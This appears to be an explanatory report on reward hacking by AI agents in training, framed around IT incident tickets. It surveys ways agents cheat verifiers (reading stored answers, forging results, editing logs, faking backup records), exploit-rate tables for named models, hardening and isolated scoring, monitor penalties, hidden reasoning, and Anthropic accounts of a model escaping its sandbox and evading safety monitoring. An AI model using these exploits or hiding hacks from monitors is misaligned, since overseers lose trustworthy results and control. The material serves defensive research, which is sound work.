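The benefits for IT work are uncertain. After training, the agent succeeded in 13.3% of its attempts at Toolathlon's monitoring and operations tasks, and it solved none of these tasks on all three attempts. It succeeded in 25.9% of its attempts at tasks involving code repositories and servers. These categories contain only five and nine tasks, respectively, and Mehta and colleagues don't give the untrained model's score for either.

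### Checking the judge by hand

People can read a sample of the runs that a judge scored highly. If 10% of those runs use a shortcut, a random sample of 30 will include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If only 2% use it, the chance falls to about 45%, so a small sample is more likely to catch a common shortcut than a new one that few runs use yet.

The reader also has to recognise the shortcut. In CHERRL, five of its authors labelled the planted feature as absent, weak or dominant in 120 answers. Although they knew which feature to look for, all five agreed on only 85 answers. Nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring labels. Someone who doesn't know what to look for would probably do better to compare answers to the same tickets from early and late in training, as the log-reading agent did.

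People sometimes disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. The models on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with expert graders, within the range that other studies report for agreement between people. If a company's engineers disagree that often about a criterion, the criterion needs clearer wording before anyone uses it as a reward.

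## Keeping the agent away from the checker

A second check an hour later would catch an agent that only restarts the invoice service, but not one that changes the stored result from "fail" to "pass". To prevent that, engineers have to remove the agent's access to the result. Removing access doesn't help when the check omits something. For example, if the check doesn't look for duplicate payment requests, an agent can send one during its ordinary work and still pass, even if the verifier is perfectly isolated.

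### Ways to reach the check

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) sorts the documented attacks on programs that grade coding agents into six classes. The examples for the invoice ticket are invented.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Reading stored answers | The agent finds the reference repair in a folder it can open |
| Forging results | The agent's own script reports that the page loads, and the verifier accepts the report |
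| Altering the check | The agent edits a log that the verifier reads |
| Interference between checks | A file left over from the first check changes the result of the second |
| Harmful output | An enormous entry in one field crashes the program that scores it |
| Misusing permitted access | The agent looks up a published solution on a site it may visit |

An agent can also forge the record of a step it skipped. For example, if company procedure requires a backup before any change to the database, the agent can skip the backup and write a line in the record marking it as finished.

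### How often agents take the opportunity

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often agents do such things without being asked. The tasks come from four families: processing data, tracing a fault through logs, speeding up a program and rebuilding a dataset from several files. Each family has six steps. The agents could run commands, and the prompt didn't mention monitoring. Some scoring scripts and precomputed data were in folders the agents could open, which Thaman says is common in public benchmarks.

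A program outside the agent's environment recomputed the correct results. Separate rules searched the command log for exploits, so a correct run could still be flagged. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers next to the logs it was supposed to search, and copied the answers. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped training a statistical model and made up plausible accuracy figures for it.

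| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
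| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The harder versions offer the same opportunities to cheat, but doing the work honestly takes a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models. The two Claude models rose from zero, and neither increase is statistically significant on its own, but a company still shouldn't assume that an agent with no exploits on easy tickets will have none on difficult ones.

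DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on worked examples, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The gap between V3's exploit rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero's 13.9% is much larger than chance would explain, but reinforcement learning may not be the only cause, because the whole second phase of training differed. V3's worked examples may have discouraged exploits that R1-Zero never learned to avoid. Thaman calls the comparison observational for this reason. A cleaner test would add reinforcement learning to one of two identical copies of a model and change nothing else.

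Models from the other companies show a similar pattern, with lower exploitation rates for general assistants than for models trained with reinforcement learning mainly to reason. But the two groups also differ in ability and training data. The two Claude 4.5 models were also trained partly with reinforcement learning, and neither exploited a standard task, so this kind of training doesn't inevitably produce a high rate.

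Thaman also reports the DeepSeek gap separately for each task family, with V3 between 0.4% and 0.8%. These figures are too low for the stated sample. Ten instances of six steps make 60 scored steps per family, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%. Even if all 35 of the model's chains, including the five with only one step, came from one family, one exploit would give 1.1%. The agreement across families is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

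**Longer chains.** In a separate test, agents had to complete up to seven steps in order, each using the results of earlier ones. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, increased moderately up to four, rose sharply at five and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step, which is the first one the agent can't check itself because the scorer uses hidden data. That would be relevant to IT work, where an agent often can't see whether a repair will last. But Thaman ran only five chains of each length per model. The average rate of 8.1% at length five is about five chains out of 65, so the exact position of the jump is uncertain.

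### What hardening removed

Hardening means changing the environment or the verifier so that a known exploit no longer works. Thaman tested four measures, first separately and then together.

| Measure | Exploit rate | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | – |
| Random file names or codes that must carry through the steps | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Verification of each step, for example by recomputing it | 4.4% | 32.3% |
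| No access to files the task doesn't require | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Scorer outside the agent's environment, with protected files and strict formats | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

(The baseline of 6.5% is higher than the 4.6% average of the 13 standard rates above, so it probably covers a different mix of runs.)

Together, the measures lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. If the agents had been using exploits to pass tasks they couldn't otherwise solve, success should have fallen further. Either the agents solved those tasks properly once the exploits were blocked, or many of the exploits had already been failing the hidden checks.

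Some of the reduction is automatic, since an agent can't read a file that is no longer there. The experiment therefore shows that the agents had fewer opportunities, not that they became less inclined to use them.

### Evidence from 2026 models

The newest models in Thaman's tests date from 2025. More recent studies, including the Incident-Arena tests in which Fu and colleagues saw hacking attempts from every model, measure different things. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) had people examine 456 runs selected from more than 31,000 public ones, and 314 (69%) contained reward hacking. That isn't a general rate, because the collection includes runs in which someone had prompted the agent to cheat. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, after the agent had done legitimate work, so a monitor that reads only the first few steps would miss most attempts.

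In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

### Scoring in a clean environment

The most effective single measure is to score the agent's work in an environment the agent has never had access to. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sets this up automatically. The software runs a known correct solution in a disposable copy of the environment and lists the files that the solution changes. After each agent run, it copies only the files on that list to a clean environment that contains the verifier, and scores them there. If the agent has replaced a program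 that the verifier relies on, the replacement isn't copied.

Zheng and colleagues estimated how many of the exploit routes in their collection each common measure would close by itself.

| Measure | Effect on the tasks that had such a route |
|---|---|
| Separate environment for the verifier | Closes 82–95% of routes for reading protected data, changing trusted files, passing in unapproved files or supplying a false reward |
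| Hiding the verifier's files until scoring | Achieves most of the same protection against reading, but not the rest |
| Limited user account for the agent | Closes about half of the routes for reading protected data or changing trusted files |
| Read-only task files | Closes about a third of the routes for changing trusted files |
| Blocking network access, or restricting system calls | Closes about 2% each |

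None of these measures helped when the verifier treated an error as a pass or when its criteria were too weak. *Avalon-M1* (2026) states that a separate grading environment limits what a submission can do while it runs, but not what it contains. In one of Zheng and colleagues' cases, an agent that had to match company records downloaded the hidden answers from a public site, converted them to the required format and got full marks from an isolated verifier.

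**Separating execution from scoring.** Even a clean environment is at risk if the verifier has to run the agent's code there. Houlamy and colleagues therefore built SplitBench, which runs the code in one place and checks the result in another. In one task, the agent extends a small programming language so that an expression returns every second letter of a word. The test environment receives the expression for "abcdef", runs the agent's code and returns the result. A separate program holds the expected answer, "ace", and compares it with the result. Code that takes over the test environment cannot pass by reporting success, because it still has to return the right letters.

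SplitBench includes converted versions of 180 of 202 tasks from two coding benchmarks, and the new scores agreed with the original ones in 98.7% of comparisons. Of 429 attacks written for these tasks and tested during the conversion, the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none.

Claude Opus 5.5 then tried to pass the converted tasks without solving them. It succeeded in 42 of 168 completed attempts when it could read the scoring code but not the expected answers, and in 22 of 139 when it had only a description of the design.

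| Why the 64 attempts passed | Number |
|---|---|
| The task's original tests were too weak | 47 |
| The attacker used answers that were already public | 12 |
| The code produced the expected results without the required feature | 3 |
| The conversion contained an error | 2 |
| SplitBench itself had a flaw | 0 |

One task was to report the number of tokens in a dataset, but its test only checked that the right number appeared somewhere in the file. The attacker submitted a file containing every number below ten million. SplitBench kept the attacker away from the expected answer, but that didn't make up for the weak test.

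SplitBench can't yet score a running service, which is an important limitation for operational work. For the invoice ticket, engineers could copy the database settings and records into a fresh copy of the service and request the page there. An agent that had replaced the real page with a static picture of an invoice would then fail the check. But the fresh copy could also hide part of the original problem. If an application keeps opening connections without closing them, the copy may work until the connections run out. A company would therefore need both the clean copy and an external check on the original system, using traffic that the agent can't control.

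Engineers need a rule for runs in which the scorer crashes. If the training software discards these runs, an agent that can crash the scorer can avoid the negative advantage that GRPO would give a failure. SplitBench counts a crash in the test environment as a failure because the agent's code controls that environment. If the container software breaks down, the run gets no verdict. *RecreationWorld* (2026) similarly voids a run when an isolation check fails, instead of lowering the score.

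Before using a verifier, engineers can test whether it is isolated from the agent by planting attacks. In *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026), the experimenters tried to read hidden answers, leave the restricted environment and submit forged success messages. The experiment could start only after the verifier had withstood every attempt.

### Using weaker models to repair verifiers

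Isolating the verifier leaves its weak checks in place, and finding them by hand is slow. Zeng and colleagues automated the search with models weaker than those they wanted to defend against. An attacking model reads the verifier's code and tries to pass without doing the task. If it succeeds, a second model changes the verifier, the environment or the list of files that may be copied across. The attacker then tries again on the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds.

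A repair that stops an attack can also reject honest work, so each repair has to pass three tests. A reviewer checks that it hasn't changed what the task requires, the software confirms that known honest solutions still pass, and a model that hasn't seen those solutions solves the task from scratch. In one case, the third test caught a repair that let all 11 saved solutions pass but blocked a file that a new honest solution needed.

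The weaker model for a set of 102 command-line tasks was GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows the results when the stronger model, Claude Opus 5, attempted the tasks honestly and when it attacked them.

| Verifier | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks without help | Attacks with published exploits | Attacks with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separated only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
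| Separated and repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separating the agent from the verifier made published exploits much less effective, but barely affected an attacker that could read the verifier's code. This is probably because such an attacker can see which requirements the verifier doesn't check and submit work that meets only the others, without tampering with the verifier. The repairs lowered the success rate of attackers with the verifier's code from 82.4% to 49.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 83.3% to 40.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

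The prompt told the attackers to pass without solving the task, so these rates don't measure how often agents cheat spontaneously. The last column may still be the safest guide for a company that trains an agent, because even though the agent won't normally see the verifier's code, it can learn a lot about what the verifier accepts over thousands of scored runs.

Repeated rounds worked better than a single repair. When Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks before repairing everything at once, with the same tests for honest work, Opus 5 still succeeded in 83.3% of attacks when given the verifier's code. But the repeated rounds had diminishing returns, as the first two lowered the attack success rate by 19 points and the last five by only 4.

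The tests for honest work were necessary, because without them the share of honest attempts that passed fell to 71.2%. Even with them, the drop was larger on another set of 155 automatically generated tasks than on the earlier set, with Gemini's honest pass rate falling from 92.5% to 84.5%. This rate counts every rewarded run, so some of the lost passes may have been unprompted exploits. Reading the newly rejected runs would show whether they were.

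The method's success depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In an earlier version, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, used Gemini 3 Flash to repair a benchmark of GPU programs, and Claude Opus 4.7's attack success rate fell from 61% to 0%. In the later experiments, Opus 5's success rate on such tasks also fell to 0% when it attacked without help, but it was 81.1% when Opus 5 had the verifier's code.

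### Shortcuts that appear during training

Engineers can close some leaks before training starts, but a better policy may find others. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes both kinds in programming tasks made from real repairs to public software. The agent receives the project as it was before the repair and earns a reward if its own repair passes the tests. Alibaba's Qwen Team removed later changes from the project's history because they could reveal the answer, and switched off network access where the task didn't need it. The team then reviewed what one of its models did in these environments.

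| Behaviour | Share of runs | Runs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitted the repair to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searched the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Changed the scoring setup | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Changed the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Looked up an external fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieved the actual solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The model still tried the leaks that the team had anticipated, but runs that did so passed less often than average. The model rarely retrieved the actual solution, but runs in which it did passed more often, so training would tend to reinforce retrieval. The table doesn't prove that retrieval caused the extra passes, since the correlation is weak (0.054) and tasks with easily found solutions may also be easier in other ways.

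Because these shortcuts depend on how the model looks for information, the team argues that no environment can rule them all out in advance. It added a monitor that searches each run for suspicious steps and reduces the reward when it finds them. After each stretch of training, another agent reads a sample of recent runs and adds any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. (The next section covers the risks of training against a monitor.)

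| Average over three benchmarks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points even though the share of clean passes rose by 20. Anyone who looked only at the tests would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. But the same monitor was used to train the model and to classify its runs, so a shortcut that the monitor doesn't detect would count as a clean pass.

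## Penalties, monitors and prompts during training

When engineers can't close every loophole, they can still change what the policy learns from runs that exploit one. A monitor is a program or model that checks each run for reward hacking. When it flags a run, the training software can lower the run's reward (a penalty) or leave it out of the update (screening). Inoculation prompting, which needs no monitor, uses a training prompt that tells the model the exploit is allowed. Engineers remove that permission before the agent is deployed.

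### One group of runs under each method

Suppose the policy attempts the invoice ticket four times. One run repairs the database, one attempts a real repair but fails, and two restart the service and close the ticket while the page briefly loads. The monitor catches only one of these two hacks. The table gives the advantages under GRPO.

| Treatment of the caught hack | Honest repair | Honest failure | Caught hack | Missed hack |
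|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (it earns 1) | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| It earns 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| It earns −1 | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 | +0.90 |
| Screening removes it | +0.71 | −1.41 | – | +0.71 |

Penalizing a detected hack makes it less likely, while screening it out only stops training from making it more likely. Under every method, an undetected hack gets the same advantage as a genuine fix.

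### How often the monitor has to be right

Suppose a missed hack earns 1, a caught hack earns 0, and the monitor catches each hack with probability *d*. A hack then earns 1 − *d* on average. If honest work succeeds with probability *p*, it earns *p* on average. Hacking pays less only if

1 − d < p

| Chance that honest work succeeds | Share of hacks the monitor must catch |
|---|---|
| 80% | More than 20% |
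| 50% | More than 50% |
| 20% | More than 80% |
| 5% | More than 95% |
| 0% | No share is enough |

Hard tickets therefore need the best monitors. If the policy solves half the tickets 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, a monitor that catches 70% of hacks is too weak for the hard half. GRPO compares runs on the same ticket, and on those tickets a hack earns 0.3 on average while honest work earns 0.05. The monitor looks good enough only when the hack's 0.3 is compared with the policy's average success rate of 50%.

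A caught hack with a reward of 0 also scores the same as an honest failure. If a group contains one hack and three honest failures, training reinforces the hack when the monitor misses it but doesn't discourage it when the monitor catches it. Training discourages hacking on such tickets only if a caught hack gets a lower reward than an honest failure.

A larger penalty creates a problem of its own when the monitor flags honest runs. Suppose a flagged run earns −*c*, the monitor catches 90% of hacks, it wrongly flags 10% of honest runs, and honest work succeeds 5% of the time. Then

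average for a hack = 0.1 − 0.9c

average for honest work = 0.045 − 0.1c

Honest work earns more than hacking when the penalty *c* is above about 0.07. When *c* is above 0.45, however, honest work earns less than 0, and an agent earns more by doing nothing, which the monitor never flags. Any penalty between these values makes honest work the best of the three options. If the monitor catches only half of the hacks, *c* would have to be above 1.14 for honest work to earn more than hacking, so no penalty makes honest work the best option.

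### Tests on a coding model

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an ICLR 2026 paper, trains Qwen3-4B, the model used in CHERRL, in two environments. In one, the model can overwrite the tests that score its code. In the other, a medical conversation, it can earn part of the reward by flattering the patient. The paper compares penalties for detected hacks, negative rewards for them, and inoculation prompting. Its best interventions matched the performance of a model trained without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. The paper also warns that monitors are imperfect and that training runs vary.

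*Steering RL Training*, a blog post, gives figures for the same model and coding loophole. A correct program earns 3 points and the right format earns 0.5. The loophole is that the scoring software calls a test function that the model can replace with its own. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. Without intervention, it found the loophole in every training run within about 100 steps and ended up hacking 79% of the time.

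Each intervention had three training runs. The percentages in the table are the average share of answers that exploited the loophole after training.

| Monitor | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect (the true labels) | About 0% | 0.9% |
| True labels with 10% flipped at random | 15%, because of one training run | – |
| Probe | 0% | Hacking took over in one of three training runs |
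| Language-model judge | No training run above 20% | Hacking took over in two of three training runs |

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. This one had learned from examples of hacking on similar problems.

Hacking rose slowly under screening even with a perfect monitor. The monitor flagged only wrong answers that passed through the loophole, so the model could still replace the test function in a correct answer and earn the full reward. This behavior became more common, along with some hacking. An IT agent could learn a similar habit if the monitor counted runs in which it both repaired the page and silenced the alarm as clean successes.

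With a perfect monitor, models trained with either penalties or screening programmed better than models trained without the loophole. Less accurate monitors led to worse performance. At equal monitor accuracy, performance was 2.3 points higher with screening than with penalties, probably because penalizing a wrongly flagged answer discourages the good code in it.

Whether hacking took over depended partly on chance. Most training runs ended with hacking rates either near zero or between 40 and 60%. Hacking took over in only one run with a penalty, which used the 90% accurate monitor. With three runs per condition, this doesn't show that a 70% accurate monitor is safer.

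The failed training run fits the arithmetic above. A caught hack lost 3 points and kept the 0.5 for format, so with 90% of hacks caught, a hack scored 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average. An honest wrong answer scored only 0.5, so hacking was still the better option on problems the model couldn't solve. According to the post, a deduction of 4 points would have lowered a hack's average to −0.1, but it would also have penalized wrongly flagged answers more.

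### More training runs and weaker results

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) repeated the coding experiment with ten training runs per condition and twice as many steps. The results were much less encouraging, with most runs still ending in hacking under an ordinary penalty from a probe or a judge. Compared with its performance before training, the model was slightly better at coding after training with the judge penalty and slightly worse with the probe penalty.

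The probe in the blog post was trained on the same kind of problem, while this one was trained on other tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Wong and colleagues therefore also built a probe from answers the model had given in three earlier training runs. When they used it to repeat those runs with the problems in the same order, the model never started hacking. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven new training runs, but its readings became less reliable as training went on. Building a probe this way requires doing a trial run first, which few companies could afford for every training run.

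Wong and colleagues created monitors with random errors by flipping 10% or 30% of the true labels. These monitors suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors (probes and judges) of similar or higher accuracy. A 90% accurate monitor with random errors misses any given hack one time in ten, whereas an equally accurate real monitor may miss one kind of hack nearly every time.

The paper also reports that, with 10% of the monitor's labels flipped, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time and received an average reward of about 1.25, compared with 0.8 for hacking. The 1.25 follows if the monitor deducts 3 points from a tenth of all honest attempts (0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3). By the same formula, hacking gets a higher average reward whenever the success rate is below 20%, which was the model's average success rate on these problems before training.

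Easier problems reduced hacking, as expected from this arithmetic. On a set where the model started at 49%, hacking took over in 60% of unmonitored training runs, compared with all runs on the standard set, and it began about 70 steps later. Extending the easier training from 400 to 800 steps changed little, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

In the medical environment, patients suggest a diagnosis that is right half the time. The reward is 1 for agreeing with the physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong suggestion, so a model that always agrees with the patient receives 0.75 on average. Wong and colleagues call flattery a worse strategy than answering correctly, but this is true only for a model that can get about three quarters of the diagnoses right. In the biography environment, the reward depends on the number of facts, and the model learns to invent them.

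Wong and colleagues then improved the interventions. They made the monitors flag more answers, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and either used a stronger judge or switched the probe from penalties to screening.

| Environment and monitor | Change in hacking with the basic design | Change with the improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | None | −22.4 points |
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
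| Biography, probe | None | −9 points |
| Biography, judge | None | −86.2 points |

In the medical environment, both improved designs reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and performance fell by at most 1.2 points. A good test score for a probe can mislead. The biography probe caught 68% of the false answers in its own training data but only about 30% of those the model produced as it learned to hack.

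### The risk of training against a monitor

A policy can avoid a penalty either by not hacking or by hacking in ways that the monitor doesn't recognise. Wong and colleagues found that models moved towards answers that the monitor misjudged, without being told to. In the earlier formula, *d* falls during training, so a penalty that was large enough at the start may later be too small.

A second judge offers limited protection. In three training runs, the accuracy of the judge that set the penalties dropped by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges that had played no part in training dropped by 30 to 34% on the same answers. For the invoice ticket, a program that restarts the service and reads the settings would be a more independent check than another judge.

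The four judges scored about equally well on a fixed test before training, so that test could not have been used to choose between them. The more capable judges worked better during training. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of coding problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before giving its verdict improved results with one judge and worsened them with the other.

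The models still learned the hack when penalties were small or rare. Larger penalties suppressed more hacking, but when Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and scaled it to the probe's score, 40% of training runs collapsed into nearly all wrong answers. Screening kept the probe's readings stable, although hacks that the probe had missed from the start could still spread.

Engineers can also use a monitor to find faults in the environment without feeding its verdicts into the reward, as with CHERRL's log-reading detector. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking while training its Claude Mythos Preview model. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model was writing notes to a reviewer whom nobody had mentioned, and adding excessive disclaimers to raise a reward for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed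 the environments and resumed from an earlier version. This approach uses extra computing time, but the policy gets no reward for fooling the monitor.

### When the reasoning no longer shows the hack

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) found that a faulty reward can make this reasoning uninformative even when training doesn't penalize any of it.

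Three models were trained on three tasks, each with a correct reward and a faulty one. In the first task, the prompt sets a word limit, but the faulty reward is given for exceeding it. In the second, the model scores two answers that people liked equally, and the faulty reward is given for favouring the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, the faulty reward goes to code that passes some but not all of its tests. Another model then read only the task and the trained model's reasoning, and judged whether the trained model was pursuing the stated task.

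Models trained on faulty rewards hacked in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on correct rewards. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the length task, some answers were three times the limit even though the reasoning was still about staying within it. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning still contained evidence of the hack, such as a draft of the faulty program.

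Yan and Hewitt propose a remedy that doesn't require engineers to know the fault in advance:

1. Train once, saving answers and their rewards every ten steps.
2. Select the five prompts on which rewards varied most.
3. Ask a language model for eight descriptions of what the reward seems to pay for.
4. Keep the description that most increases an untrained model's reward when it appears in the prompt.
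5. Train again from the start, with this description in the prompt for half the runs, so that the model learns to mention the real target in its reasoning.

The monitor then caught 85% of the hacks. Yan and Hewitt also multiply the share of runs that the monitor flags from faultily trained models by the share it does not flag from correctly trained ones. This combined score rose from 0.17 to 0.59. False alarms increased too, especially on the task of scoring two answers.

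The remedy makes hacking easier to see, but it only lowered the average rate from 87% to 79%. An engineer might find step 4 more useful than step 5. According to one description from the length task, answers over the word limit received high rewards. An engineer who read a description such as "the reward is high when the ticket is closed, whether or not the page loads" would know what to repair before anyone trained again.

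### Changing the training method instead

In the text-based grid worlds described earlier, Çağatan and Zhao tried several standard reinforcement-learning remedies on models that had settled on an exploit, but none removed it.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Credit for single steps, by comparing actions taken from the same state | Same exploit |
| A prompt that asks the model to explore and question the obvious move | More exploration at first, then the same exploit |
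| A memory of ten past steps instead of two | Same exploit |
| A small bonus for varied output | Same exploit |
| A bonus ten times larger | Incoherent output |

According to Çağatan and Zhao, the models never tried the better route because they were competent enough to find a nearby reward at once. In another grid, models learned to walk into water because drowning ended the attempt and avoided the small penalty for each further step. An IT agent penalized for every tool call could learn to give up early for the same reason.

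A newer change to the training method looks more promising. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalizes changes in the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of the prompt, which is meant to preserve how it understands the task while leaving it free to change its answers. On three tasks, hacking stayed under 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training, and true accuracy was as good or better. The method needs no monitor, but exploiting the loophole still earns as much reward as before, and nobody has shown that the effect would last through a long training run on operational work.

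Cleaning the examples a model imitates before reinforcement learning may be simpler. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model had learned to hack from worked examples at this stage, and removing those examples kept hacking near zero throughout the later training. A company that first trains its model to imitate old tickets should remove the ones that staff closed without a fix.

### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

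*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested permission prompts in supervised training, where a model learns from fixed examples. If the examples contain code written only to pass the tests, the training prompt asks for that kind of code. The model can then learn to write it on request, and is less likely to write it when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

Permission prompts were less reliable in *Steering RL Training*. Some models rarely hacked once the permission was removed, while others almost always did. The prompt that gave the best protection also reduced coding performance the most. In *Countdown-Code*, permission prompts suppressed hacking faster than penalties did, and every method brought it below 20%, but only penalties and cleaned examples preserved performance on the real task. One likely drawback of permission prompts is that a model that takes the permitted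 exploit gets no practice at solving the task honestly.

Anthropic used permission for a different purpose. In the company's November 2025 study, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, models that discovered reward hacks in Anthropic's production coding environments went on to misbehave in other settings. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute, summarises that study and reports some of the same spread of misbehaviour outside production training.

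According to *Steering RL Training*, Anthropic's study found that both accurate penalties and permission prompts limited this spread. The study did not measure how permission affected performance or how much hacking remained after the permission was removed. Permission may therefore stop a model that fakes ticket closures from misbehaving elsewhere but do little to reduce the fake closures.

### Anthropic's follow-up with 80 faulty environments

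In August 2026, Anthropic described a larger test in which it trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments that models had already hacked or that reviewers had found to be hackable. The model became strongly motivated to score highly. In simulations, it broke out of its restricted environment, attacked simulated company systems, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. The model did not behave as badly before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

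The comparison with the earlier version of the same model is good evidence that the faulty environments caused the change. The size of the effect is hard to judge, however, because another language model simulated every tool's response and Anthropic's announcement gives no rates. The result also may not apply to a company that has one faulty ticket environment rather than 80.

Anthropic also found evidence that separate training in good conduct can substantially reduce reward hacking, though it doesn't present this as a complete solution. In a later assessment of incidents where its models accessed real systems without authorization, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe, and that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

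Anthropic's review of its production environments may be more useful to other companies. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as hackable rewards, broken tasks and wrong settings. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic identifies tasks that are impossible to solve without cheating as a major source of misbehaviour. This fits the detector calculation, in which every undetected hack raises the agent's reward when *p* is 0. Somebody should therefore confirm that each training ticket has a permitted repair.

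### Instructions not to cheat

Models can't be relied on to follow an instruction when the reward contradicts it. In Yan and Hewitt's length task, the prompt stated the word limit, but after training on the faulty reward, all three models exceeded it every time. When the experimenters removed the limit from the prompt, the models exceeded it 89% of the time on average, so stating the limit gave no visible protection.

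Clear instructions still matter when the agent would otherwise have to guess what it may do. Anthropic advises writing a boundary as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a claim that the internet is unavailable. In the incidents it investigated, the claim was false, which may have led the models to doubt that the systems they reached were real. An IT prompt should likewise tell the agent not to change the memory settings, rather than that it can't. Anthropic doesn't support its advice with a controlled comparison.

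### Objections to applying the coding results

Researchers running the coding experiments can determine exactly which answers are hacks, which most companies can't do. For example, a program can detect that the model has replaced a test function. But a restart that hides a fault uses the same command as a restart that fixes one, so a monitor given only the commands can't distinguish them.

Operational runs are also much longer. Wong and colleagues' models wrote a single answer without reasoning, while the average attempt in Incident-Arena took 68 steps. If a monitor checks each step separately and wrongly flags 0.5% of them, about 29% of honest 68-step runs will contain a false alarm. The rarer hacking is, the larger the share of flags that are false. If hacking occurs in 2% of runs, and the monitor flags 90% of those runs and 10% of honest ones, about 84% of the flagged runs are honest.

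Another objection is that nearly all the detailed figures come from one small model, Qwen3-4B. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, and found that Qwen 3 models were slow to learn hacking unless explicitly asked to look for exploits. After training on some exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized to new ones much more readily. Results from Qwen3-4B could therefore understate how far a hack would spread in another agent.

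Regardless of these details, the calculation of when hacking has a higher expected reward than honest work applies to any ticket for which a company can estimate the honest success rate and the share of hacks it catches. Engineers can estimate that share by planting known bad runs among real ones, and can repeat the test with new examples from the current policy as training proceeds.

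## A reward for one IT incident, designed and tested

In this invented incident, a company's payroll service starts returning errors minutes after the company installs release 4.2. The agent must roll the service back to release 4.1, enter release 4.2 in the ticket's cause field and change nothing else. It ends the run by submitting a note as JSON (structured text that programs can read), and it can hand the ticket to a person in the same submission.

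### Two rewards and five runs

A designer in a hurry might score the text and the visible effort. Call this the activity reward:

activity reward = 0.2 for valid JSON + 0.2 for a note over 400 characters + 0.3 × word overlap with a reference note + 0.1 per diagnostic call, up to three

The state reward ignores the text and compares the system before and after the run:

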